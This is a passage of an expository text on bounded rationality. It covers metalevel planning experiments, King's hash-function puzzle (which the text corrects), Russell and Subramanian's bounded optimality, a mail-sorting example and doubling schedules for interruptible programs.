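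*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) compared people's planning with the optimal metalevel policy. Nobody can observe which steps a person considers while planning, so the task required participants to click on a step to see its value.

In the first experiment, 95 people each completed 25 rounds in which they moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Every position in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, participants could click on positions to reveal their values, starting next to the spider and working outwards. They had to wait three seconds after each click. They earned one cent for every two points.

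This task has over four billion metalevel states, each a pattern of revealed values. In each state, a person can either click on a position to reveal its value or stop and take the path with the highest expected total. The researchers calculated the optimal policy for a range of penalties per click and estimated which penalty best fitted each person's behaviour.

People earned on average 0.92 points per round less than the maximum possible with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. They clicked on the path that looked best so far 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 74.6% and 100% for the optimal policy, depending on the cost. Like the optimal policy, people tended to stop when one path was clearly ahead of the next best, but they responded less strongly to this lead than the optimal policy did.

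The models were also tested on clicks that had not been used to fit them. The optimal policy predicted these clicks best for 45 people, and some version of "continue the path that looks best" did so for 41. This is weak evidence that people weigh the value of each click, because the simpler strategy earns almost as much in this web.

A second experiment separated the two explanations better by changing where the large gains and losses were. It had 298 participants, each in one of three conditions, and the spider chose between four paths of five steps:

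| Large gains and losses | What the optimal policy resembles |
|---|---|
| Only on the first step | Check the start of each path before going further |
| On any step | Continue the path that looks best so far |
| Only on the last step | Follow one path to the end before trying another |

In each condition, people's clicks matched the corresponding strategy better than the other two. Someone who always continued the best-looking path would not have changed strategy between conditions. But when large values could be on any step, a version of that simple strategy predicted people's clicks better than the optimal policy did.

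In a third experiment, 291 people could click on any position from the beginning. When the largest values were at the end, most people looked there first, as the optimal policy does. When the values were equally variable everywhere, 92.4% of clicks were on positions that people could reach from the start or from one they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. People did only slightly worse because of this preference for planning forwards. The preference appeared again when 93 people planned road trips by typing in the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal policy predicted their searches best only after the researchers added a preference for forward planning to all the models.

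Clicking on a hidden number is more like buying information than calculating, and participants did not have to remember the numbers they had found because these stayed on the screen. They also practised on small problems with immediate feedback. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan less well in larger problems that they have to hold in memory.

The experiments also don't show how people come so close to a policy that takes a computer a lot of computation to find. It seems unlikely that they use the one-step rule, which needs much less calculation, since in these tasks it earned less than the optimal policy and was generally poor at predicting people's clicks. People may instead learn good strategies from experience, although it is unclear how they could do so within a few dozen rounds when there are billions of possible states.

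## Guessing a scrambled input: judging the whole program instead of each act

In a metalevel decision process, as in the farmer's problem, the best policy makes the best choice in every state. This may not hold for an agent that runs a program on a machine with limited time and memory, because improving one choice can make others worse. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* (King, 2025) gives an example that uses a hash function.

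A hash function turns a string of bits (0s and 1s) into another string of a fixed length. Computing the output takes little time, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different output, so comparing outputs doesn't help find the input either. Programmers use hash functions to store passwords and to check that two copies of a file match. King's example uses SHA-3, which has been a US government standard since 2015.

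King generated a random string of 512 bits, put it through SHA-3 and published the scrambled result. The puzzle is to guess how many times the digit "e" occurs in the original string when it is written in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and a to f.

The original contains the letter e 10 times, so the best answer is 10. But someone who has only the scrambled string has no practical way to find this out. King suggests that for an agent with realistic limits on computation, a nearly optimal policy is to answer with the average number of e's every time, including this time.

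### Correcting the example

Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so the 512-bit string has 128 digits and the average number of es is 128/16 = 8. Eight is also the most likely number, with a probability of about 14%, compared with about 10% for ten. King takes the average to be 32, which is 512 divided by 16. The chance of exactly 32 es is about one in a hundred billion, so a program that always answered 32 would almost never be right.

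A reader of the post also pointed out that different inputs to a hash function can produce the same output, so a scrambled string may not have a single original. If SHA-3 behaves like a random function, about 37% of the possible 512-bit outputs don't come from any 512-bit input, and many others come from several. Defining the original as the alphabetically first input that produces the string would make it unique, but an agent that found one such input would still have to rule out any earlier ones.

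In reply, King suggested replacing SHA-3 with a random permutation, which shuffles all $2^{512}$ strings so that each one is the scrambled version of exactly one original. The agent can look up the scrambled version of any string, but it can't look up the original of a scrambled string.

An agent that tries $q$ different strings would then find the original with probability $q/2^{512}$. Since $2^{512}$ is about $10^{154}$, even $10^{30}$ tries would succeed with probability about $10^{-124}$. Storing answers in advance hardly helps, because a memory with room for $10^{24}$ of them would cover about one string in $10^{130}$. King left the formal proof as an exercise, but these figures support his conclusion if 32 is replaced with 8.

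### Right answers that no program can combine

King begins his post by defining a rational agent in two ways, as one that follows the policy with the highest expected utility and as one that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The Bellman equation makes these definitions equivalent for an agent without limits, but they are not equivalent in the puzzle.

For any particular scrambled string, some very short program gives the right answer. A program that always prints "10", for example, is correct for King's string. Over all strings, however, that program is correct about 10% of the time, while one that always prints "8" is correct about 14% of the time.

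Suppose a smaller version of the problem has only eight scrambled strings, all equally likely. The agent receives one of them and earns 1 for naming its original and 0 otherwise. Its machine is too slow to search for the original, but it can store the answers for two strings. If the agent receives any other string, it gives no answer.

| Answers in memory | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 | Strings 4 to 8 | Expected score |
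|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All eight (doesn't fit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are 28 ways to fill the memory with two correct answers, each with an expected score of ¼. For every string, some program that fits in the memory answers correctly, but none answers all eight correctly.

The argument that a best policy must take the best action in every state fails here, because correcting the answer to one string sometimes changes the answer to another. The program that stores answers 1 and 2 does badly on string 3, but adding answer 3 would mean deleting one of the others, which would leave the expected score at ¼. This program is therefore as good as any the machine can run, although some other program would do better in six of the eight states.

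Let $F$ be the set of policies that programs on the machine can produce. For any such set,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_{\pi \in F} u(s,\pi(s)) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in F} \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,\pi(s)).$$

The left side uses the best policy for each state separately, while the right side uses the best single policy for all of them. With eight strings, the left side is 1 and the right side is ¼. The two sides are always equal if, however we assign a policy from $F$ to each state, some single policy in $F$ takes the same action in each state as the policy assigned to it. The set of policies in an ordinary Markov decision process has this property.

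The Bellman equation values later states in the same way as the left side, so it can also lead to a bad decision at an earlier stage. Suppose the agent can either stay out or give up ½ to enter and see one of the eight strings. The equation gives each string a value of 1, because the right answer is one of the available actions, so entering appears to be worth 1 − ½ = ½. But the best program wins only a quarter of the time, so entering is worth ¼ − ½ = −¼, and the agent should stay out.

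Programs that learn by trial and error can make the same mistake. Q-learning, a common method, adjusts its estimates of $Q^*$ to bring the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together. Large problems have too many states to store an estimate for each, so programmers use a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters. Changing a parameter to correct the estimate for one state then alters the estimates for others.

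*ConQUR* (2020) describes an example from Lu and colleagues (2018) in which the ideal policy takes the same action in every state, but no setting of the parameters produces that policy. The best policy the parameters can produce earns 0.5, and Q-learning settles on one that earns 0.3. The error comes from delusional bias, which *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) defines as estimating values from sequences of actions that no single available policy could take. Relatedly, methods that alternate between evaluating and improving a policy can settle on an arbitrarily bad one, even when some setting of the parameters produces the best policy.

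King's title is slightly overstated. The Bellman equation is still correct for an agent that can carry out any policy. A similar equation, without the maximum, gives the value of any one program, provided the state includes the contents of the machine's memory. The equation for a metalevel decision process is valid only for an agent that can follow any policy over its states of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian criticize metalevel rationality for this reason, saying it "assumes unconstrained optimization over the space of deliberations".

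### The definition of bounded optimality

*Bounded optimality*, a page by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, traces the idea to a paper he presented in 1987. He describes the goal as optimising an agent's expected utility over a sequence of challenges, such as those it meets in its lifetime. Russell and Subramanian defined the idea formally in 1995 by separating an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it.

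They begin with the agent function, which describes only what the agent does. Time passes in steps, and at each step $t$ the agent perceives something and acts. If $\mathbf{O}^t$ is the set of possible sequences of perceptions up to time $t$, and $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of actions, the agent function is

$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}.$$

Doing nothing counts as an action, so the function also describes what the agent does while it is still thinking.

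An environment $E$ consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two rules. One rule gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The other gives what the agent perceives in each state. Russell and Subramanian make both rules deterministic for simplicity and represent uncertainty by a probability distribution over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The small puzzle has eight environments, one for each string, each with probability 1/8.

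The architecture $M$ is the machine. It has a finite set of programs that it can run, $\mathcal{L}_M$. In each time step it takes a program $l$, the present internal state $i$ and the latest perception $o$, and produces a new internal state $i'$ and an action $a$:

$$(i', a) = M(l, i, o)$$

An internal state might be the contents of the working memory. Reaching a decision may take many steps.

A program $l$ running on $M$ produces an agent function, $\text{Agent}(l,M)$. Because of delays, the action that follows a perception may not be a response to it. It may be a response to something the agent perceived much earlier. The feasible agent functions are those that some program on the machine produces:

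$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l,M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M\}$$

An answer can be computable without being feasible to compute in time. A program that tries every possible original in turn will eventually unscramble King's string, so the correct answer is computable. But at a trillion tries a second, the search would take more than $10^{141}$ seconds on average, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. This program's agent function is to do nothing for all that time and then answer. The agent function that gives the correct answer within a minute is not feasible on any machine anyone could build.

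To compare programs, Russell and Subramanian let $\text{effects}(f,E)$ be the history of states that results when an agent with function $f$ acts in environment $E$. A utility function $U$ gives a number to every such history. The value of a program is its expected utility over the set of environments:

$$V(l,M,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l,M),E))$$

A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, whether or not any machine can produce it. A bounded-optimal agent has a program with the highest value among those its machine can run:

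$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{f} V(f,\mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Several programs may tie for the highest expected utility. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) restates the definition so that a bounded-optimal program must have a higher expected utility than any other program. Taken literally, this means the machine with room for two answers has no bounded-optimal program, because 28 programs share the highest score. The original definition counts all 28 as bounded-optimal.

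### The best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a personal computer that plays chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules. Its utility is the number of points it scores. A perfectly rational player would choose moves that maximise its expected points. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on the computer can play this way.

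A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time. Its agent function includes the time it spends searching, and so differs from that of a perfectly rational player.

Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of memory for programs. A megabyte is $2^{20}$ bytes of eight bits each, so the memory holds $2^{26}$ bits, or about 67 million. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are

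$$2^{2^{26}}$$

possible programs. Written out, this number has more than 20 million digits. Only a small proportion of these programs play legal chess, but each has some expected score against the grandmasters under tournament conditions. The list of scores is finite, so at least one program has the highest score and is bounded-optimal.

### Who does the optimising

An agent that has to choose its own best decision procedure faces a regress, because it must also decide how to make that choice. A bounded-optimal agent avoids the regress by running the program it has, while someone else, such as an engineer or a theorist, compares that program with the alternatives. Russell and Subramanian therefore treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, external to the agent.

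The comparison includes every level of deciding how to decide. Some chess programs spend part of their time deciding which moves to examine, and a few might spend time deciding how to make that decision. All of these are among the $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, and their scores reflect the time these decisions take, because the clock runs while they work. Lipman needed an infinite sequence of ever larger sets of options to include every way of thinking, but here the set is finite because the memory is limited.

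The designer may still face a regress. An engineer cannot test that many programs and has to decide how long to look for a good one, which is Conlisk's F(P) again. Mongin's warning about moving the regress from the agent to the theorist therefore applies to anyone who wants to find the best program. The regress doesn't affect the definition, because a best program exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Natural selection and machine training can also improve programs without anyone deciding how to search.

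The designer must also specify which environments matter and how likely each is. If string 3 turns up half the time in the small puzzle and the other seven strings are equally likely, the best programs store answer 3 and one other answer, for an expected score of ½ + 1/14, or 4/7. If King's string is the only one the agent can receive, the best program prints "10" without calculating anything. Always answering 8 is a good policy only for an agent that may receive many different strings.

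Russell and Subramanian observe that metalevel rationality coincides with bounded optimality when the designer prepares for a single decision in a single situation. This case has little practical use, since a designer who knew the situation exactly could work out the answer beforehand and store it.

### No verdict on a single act

According to King, we cannot say whether a particular action is rational for a bounded agent, only whether its whole policy is. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, also concludes that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". He thinks we can't answer what an agent should do when it can't calculate what it should do, and can ask only which configuration would lead it to do best on average.

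Russell and Subramanian compare this to the change in moral philosophy from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules for acting. Philosophers made that change because what is rational for an individual can conflict with what is rational for society, not because good acts are hard to compute. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to bounded optimality in 1986, in discussing how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students. He concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

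Giving up judgements about single acts has a drawback, because people make them all the time and they often seem right. Thorstad discusses a well-known question about a bat and a ball that together cost \$1.10, where the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Relying on quick methods for such questions may be a good policy overall, since checking every answer takes effort. But people who see their mistake usually withdraw the answer instead of defending it as the product of a good policy.

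Thorstad objects to theories that count an act as rational whenever a rational procedure produces it. He proposes judging the act and the procedure separately, so that a rational procedure can produce an irrational act. Bounded optimality is compatible with this view because its definition ranks programs, not acts. Only King and Russell's further claim, that acts cannot be judged at all, conflicts with Thorstad's view.

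However, judging acts separately from procedures still requires a standard for acts, such as Thorstad's example of expected utility, and it does not settle which probabilities to use. If the agent's probabilities must respect every mathematical fact, 10 is the only rational answer to King's puzzle, as in Savage's theory. If they may reflect what the agent has not calculated, the rational answer is 8.

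One can also criticise an act indirectly, by comparing programs. If the machine in the small puzzle has only one answer in memory and fails on string 3, the failure shows a fault in the program, because the memory had room for answer 3. If the memory already holds two correct answers, the same failure shows no fault. Similarly, whether answering "10 cents" reveals a bad habit depends on how much time and effort a habit of checking would take across all the questions a person answers.

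Bounded optimality also gives no advice to an agent in the middle of a decision. A chess player with ten minutes left cannot compare all the programs she might run, or switch to a better one before her next move. At most she can follow habits she acquired earlier. These may include a rule for directing her thinking, such as Russell's suggestion that an agent perform the computations it expects to improve its decision fastest. A good program may well contain such a rule, but the rule is justified by its effect on her results over many games, and it may waste time on this move.

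Judging programs instead of acts also makes the theory harder to test on people. Russell notes that many researchers now reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as evidence of bounded optimality, and that with enough assumptions one can show that apparent mistakes come from a program that suits the brain's limitations. A single mistake can't refute such a claim, because the best program also makes mistakes. An observer who sees an agent fail on string 3 learns almost nothing about whether its program is the best. If the agent answers only one of the eight strings correctly, the observer can conclude that its program is not the best, but only after finding out independently that the agent's memory has room for two answers.

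## A mail-sorting machine: building a program that is provably the best for its hardware

Nobody knows which chess program is bounded-optimal, so Russell and Subramanian studied a much simpler case, an automated mail sorter, and proved which programs are best for it.

The sorter scans the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a sorting bin or a reject bin. If a letter is still waiting when the next one arrives, the machine jams. Each letter is drawn at random, unaffected by what happened to the previous one, and the total utility is the sum over all letters. A program that does better per letter on average therefore does better overall.

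### Three procedures and a deadline

The machine can run several decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Procedure $i$ takes time $t_i$ and has quality $q_i$, the expected reward from acting on its recommendation. If a correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a wrongly sorted one 0, the quality is the probability of choosing the right bin.

A program is a fixed sequence of procedures. The machine runs them in order on the same scanned image and stores the recommendation of the best one finished so far. It acts on that recommendation when the sequence ends or when the arrival of the next letter signals the deadline.

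Suppose there are three procedures:

- quick, with a quality of 0.2 in 2 seconds
- medium, with a quality of 0.5 in 5 seconds
- slow, with a quality of 0.7 in 7 seconds

If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds per letter, that is the medium procedure, and with 8 seconds it is the slow one. Running another procedure first can't improve the final answer and may delay it past the deadline.

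If there is no deadline but each second lowers a program's value by $c$, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q_i - ct_i$. When $c$ is 0.05, the quick procedure is worth 0.10, the medium one 0.25 and the slow one 0.35. Running the quick procedure before the slow one would lower the value to 0.7 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.25, because the machine would spend time on both and use only one answer. Of these three procedures, the slow one is best whenever $c$ is below 0.1, and all three have negative value when $c$ is above 0.1.

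A sequence of several procedures can be useful only when the deadline is uncertain. Let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has come by time $t$, let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$th procedure in the sequence finishes, and let $Q_i$ be the best quality among the first $i$. The value of a sequence $s$ of $m$ procedures is

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\right]Q_i,$$

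where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1. Each term is the probability that the deadline falls after procedure $i$ has finished and before the next one has, multiplied by the quality of the answer available then.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, running all three procedures in order gives

$$(0.7 - 0.2)\times 0.2 + (1 - 0.7)\times 0.5 + (1 - 1)\times 0.7 = 0.25.$$

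The slow procedure contributes nothing because it would finish after 14 seconds. The other programs compare as follows:

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Medium, slow | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the best value, and one of them is a single procedure, so there is no reason yet to run a sequence. They tie because each procedure in this example has a quality of exactly 0.1 per second of running time. With a uniform deadline and two procedures that both fit, running the faster one first helps only if it has more quality per second than the slower one. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it before the medium one would have a value of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the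 best single procedure would still have a value of 0.25.

The signal also matters because, without it, the machine would get nothing if the deadline passed before it acted. If it waited for the medium procedure to finish after the quick one, it would act at 7 seconds and get only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Russell and Subramanian leave aside the case without a signal, which they illustrate with a researcher who has to decide whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk being scooped.

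### The order of the procedures

A performance profile is a graph of the quality of the machine's answer against the time at which it is interrupted. For "quick, medium", the quality is 0 until 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds and 0.5 after that. When the deadline is uniformly distributed, a program's value is proportional to the area under its profile up to the last possible deadline. The area here is 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and dividing by the 10 seconds gives 0.25 again.

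If one program's profile is never below another's, the first program is at least as good for every distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian use this to narrow the search for the best sequence:

- Some best sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. A procedure that runs after a better one never supplies the answer, so the designer can remove it.
- The same sequence can also be in order of running time. If a slow procedure comes just before a faster and better one, removing the slow one brings the better answer forward.
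- Adding a better procedure at the end never lowers the value, because the signal will interrupt it if there isn't time. Some best sequence therefore ends with the highest-quality procedure available.

With three procedures there are 15 possible sequences without repeats, but only seven of them are in order of quality. With 40 procedures the ordering rule reduces about $2 \times 10^{48}$ sequences to about $10^{12}$. (Russell and Subramanian's formula for the unordered sequences gives too small a number, 9 instead of 15 for three procedures.)

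Even $10^{12}$ sequences are too many to compare individually, so Russell and Subramanian build the best sequence step by step. They fill in a table with the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$. Adding a procedure to a sequence raises its value by the improvement in quality times the probability that the deadline falls after the new finishing time. For example, the quick procedure alone is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding the medium one raises the quality by 0.3 in the 30% of cases where the deadline falls after 7 seconds, which brings the total to 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25.

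For $n$ procedures with a total running time of $L$, the number of steps grows as $n^2L$. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million. But the table has a column for every unit of time, so measuring in milliseconds instead of seconds makes it a thousand times larger. Rounding the times gives a nearly optimal sequence with much less computation. For some deadline distributions, exact methods take a number of steps that doesn't depend on $L$. The number grows as $n^2$ when the deadline is exponentially distributed, or uniform over a period longer than all the procedures together, and as $n^3$ when it is uniform over a shorter period.

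### Forty networks and a stream of letters

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated sorter. A real sorter described by Boser and colleagues in 1992 used a single neural network on a chip. The simulation had 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and a network that ran for $t$ seconds had an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. The accuracy is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 97% after four, so most of the improvement comes early. Another procedure took no time and recommended the reject bin, so the machine always had an answer when the next letter arrived.

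They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule chose the network that would finish before the next letter arrived in 90% of cases, and the other used a threshold of 50%. The 90% rule did badly when letters came quickly, and the 50% rule when they came slowly. The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware. At slower rates, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer letters.

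In another test the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds while the gaps became more variable. The sequence's results hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

Horvitz had asked for something similar in 1987, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. He wanted the value of a system's answers to fall gradually as its computing resources shrink, which he called graceful degradation. A single slow network gives no answer until it finishes, whereas a sequence of networks gives a rough answer early and a better one later.

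The program is the best only among fixed sequences of the given procedures, because the machine in the model can run nothing else. A real computer could stop early on a clearly printed zip code, combine the answers of two networks, or let one network reuse another's partial results. Russell and Subramanian mention reusing partial results as a subject for further work.

### Learning the procedures

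So far the designer knows the procedures, their qualities and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who must learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm looks for the best procedure that takes that long and estimates its quality. The designer then builds a sequence as before.

This can go wrong in two ways. The learned procedures may be worse than the best ones with the same running times, and the estimates of their quality may be wrong, so that the designer puts together the wrong sequence. Suppose that each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with its running time and that each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. Then the program loses at most

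$$\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

compared with the best possible one. The second error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence by $\epsilon_q$ and underrate a better one by the same amount. If the procedures are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates within 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04.

The learning algorithm meets each of these limits only with some probability. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a learned procedure misses its limit and $\delta_q$ the probability that an estimate does. Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$, where $m$ is the number of procedures in the best program. This is slightly too optimistic, because badly overestimating a procedure that doesn't belong in the best program could still mislead the designer. The estimates therefore have to be accurate for all the candidates,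 not only those $m$.

The learning also takes place before the sorter starts work, and the resources it uses aren't counted. Russell and Subramanian leave open how bounded optimality applies to an agent that learns while it works. If its program is too small to hold everything it will need, there may be no stable best program, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself.

### Good up to a constant factor

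Strict bounded optimality is so sensitive to detail that saving a single instruction could make one program better than another. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem by comparing how running times grow and ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort a list grows as $n^2$ or as $n \log n$, but not whether each step takes one instruction or two.

Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. Let $n$ measure how complex an environment is, and let $V^*(l,M,n,\mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ on machine $M$ gets in any environment of complexity $n$ in the set $\mathbf{E}$. Write $kM$ for the same machine made $k$ times faster. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

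$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E}) \;\geq\; V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

In words, if the program has a machine $k$ times faster, its worst result on sufficiently hard cases is at least as good as any rival's. They describe such a program as "basically along the right lines". Other versions of the definition use average results or give the machine $k$ times more memory.

A program that takes three times as many steps as the best rival on every case meets the definition with $k = 3$. A program that takes $n^2$ steps where a rival takes $n$ may not, because the speedup it needs to match the rival grows with $n$. For ordinary problems, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, the definition picks out exactly the algorithms that computer scientists call optimal up to a constant factor.

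The definition assumes a faster machine instead of giving the program more time because letters would keep arriving during the extra time. An agent of this kind also decides how long to think, so one can't just let it run three times longer.

### One program for every kind of deadline

The best sequence for one distribution of deadlines can be poor for another. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for a universal program, one that is asymptotically bounded-optimal no matter how the value of an answer changes with time. They adapt a method that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991.

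*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains the distinction behind that method, which is between interruptible and contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any time and will return its best answer so far. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it is stopped early. Contract algorithms are often easier to write, but many tasks need interruptible ones.

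To turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one, run it again and again with time budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the answer from the longest finished run. The run with budget $2^i$ finishes at time

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^i = 2^{i+1} - 1.$$

It remains the longest finished run until the next one ends, at time $2^{i+2} - 1$. An interruption at time $t$ during that period therefore satisfies $t < 2^{i+2} - 1$, so

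$$2^i > \frac{t+1}{4} > \frac{t}{4}.$$

If an interruption comes at time $t$, after the first run has ended, the longest finished run therefore had a budget of more than $t/4$. Just before time 15, for example, the longest finished run had a budget of 4, and an interruption loses the work of the run with a budget of 8, which is about to end. On a machine four times faster, the same schedule will by time $t$ have finished a run that would have taken more than time $t$ on the original machine.

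Doubling is the best choice. If each budget is $b$ times the previous one, the worst ratio between the time of the interruption and the longest finished run approaches

$$\frac{b^2}{b-1}.$$

The ratio is 4 when $b$ is 2, and 4.5 when $b$ is either 1.5 or 3. It rises with smaller steps because too much time goes to short runs, and with larger steps because the wait for the next result is too long. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) reports a later proof that no schedule on a single processor has a ratio below 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules reach 4, under very mild assumptions.

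For the sorter, the universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. The first deadline has to be shorter than the fastest procedure's running time, so that the schedule can't miss anything early on. With the quick, medium and slow procedures, the universal program does nothing, then runs quick, quick again and slow. On a machine four times faster, quick first finishes after 0.5 seconds and slow after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the sequence "quick, medium" reaches a quality of 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the universal program's profile on the faster machine is never lower.

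The factor is exactly 4 only if each part of the universal program is fully optimal for its own deadline. If part $j$ is only asymptotically bounded-optimal and needs a machine $k_j$ times faster, Russell and Subramanian's result requires a speed-up of at least $4 \max_j k_j$. For example, if each part needs a machine three times faster, the factor is 12. The result also requires the $k_j$ to have a maximum, because no constant speed-up would be enough if later parts needed ever faster machines.

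The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a deadline signal, it stops when the signal comes. If an answer instead loses value with each second, the best time to stop depends on how quickly the value falls, which the program isn't given. Russell and Subramanian therefore give it an aspiration level, like that of Simon's satisficing agent. The level is the quality of the answer that the best program for that rate of loss would give, and the universal program stops as soon as it has an answer at least as good. But someone has to work out the level for each rate of loss, so in this case the program isn't fully independent of the time pressure.

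They hope that universal programs will serve as parts of larger systems. If we know how to divide a fixed amount of time among the parts, the doubling schedule makes the whole system interruptible. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that when the parts form a certain kind of tree, the computation needed to divide the time grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

### What a factor of four costs

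A constant factor can matter a lot in practice. A program can be asymptotically bounded optimal even if it needs a machine a million times faster. The definition also ignores all cases below some level of difficulty, which might include every letter the sorter will ever handle. Russell and Subramanian say only that they would be happy with such a program "unless $k$ were enormous".

For the universal program the factor is at least known, but comparing programs on different machines hides part of the loss. With a deadline uniform over 0 to 10 seconds, the three procedures give these values:

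| Machine | Universal program | Best program for this deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Four times faster | 0.5525 | 0.5775 |

On the original machine, the universal program loses more than a third of the value, because it runs the quick procedure twice and can't finish the slow one before 11 seconds. On the faster machine, it loses about 4%. Most of its advantage over the original best program therefore comes from the hardware.

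The factor of 4 is for the worst possible moment of interruption, but in this example a machine about a third faster would be enough for the universal program to reach a value of 0.25. A designer who knows the distribution of deadlines should still build the best sequence for it. The universal program is useful when the designer doesn't know the distribution or expects it to change.

### When the machine or the mail changes

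The best program depends on the machine and on the environments it will run in. If the deadline is uniform over 0 to 20 seconds instead of 0 to 10, the slow procedure is worth 0.455 and the medium one 0.375, so the medium procedure is no longer among the best programs. The slow procedure also overtakes the medium one if the machine is four times faster.

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, presses this objection, although he considers bounded optimality the right goal. He asks what happens if the designer's beliefs about the environment are completely wrong. He also describes an agent, Mary, who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and earns 1 for each correct one. Even if we specify exactly how much computation she can use, no known learning method is clearly the best for her across different subjects. An agent may also have to divide its resources among so many tasks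 that it isn't bounded-optimal for any one of them.

Das's answer is that designers should test agents on problems as realistic as possible and use the best program known so far, the one they would trust to run their own affairs. He suggests that economists do the same when they model people. To model a trader in a financial market, for example, they should use the program they would trust with their own money. This gives economists a definite model, but the model changes whenever engineers find a better program, even though the traders may not have changed.

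Russell and Subramanian expect asymptotic bounded optimality to make designs more stable. They speculate, without proof, that the same design will remain good over fairly wide changes in speed, memory and complexity, as long as the machine is neither so small that every change matters nor so powerful that it can compute the perfect action. The universal program removes most of the dependence on deadlines, but its quality still depends on the letters, because a network trained on typed addresses will do worse if most of the mail is handwritten.

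### Searching for a good program

The sorter's designer can find the best sequence quickly because each procedure has one fixed quality and every letter goes through the same sequence. Most agents need to respond differently to different situations, which can make the search much harder.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) study one such problem in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. They examine the theory that people rely on a "toolbox" of simple rules fitted to their surroundings. Each rule lists a few cues in a fixed order, each paired with an action, such as "if he smiles, trust him", and has a default action if none of the cues is present. Another rule of the same form selects which rule to use.

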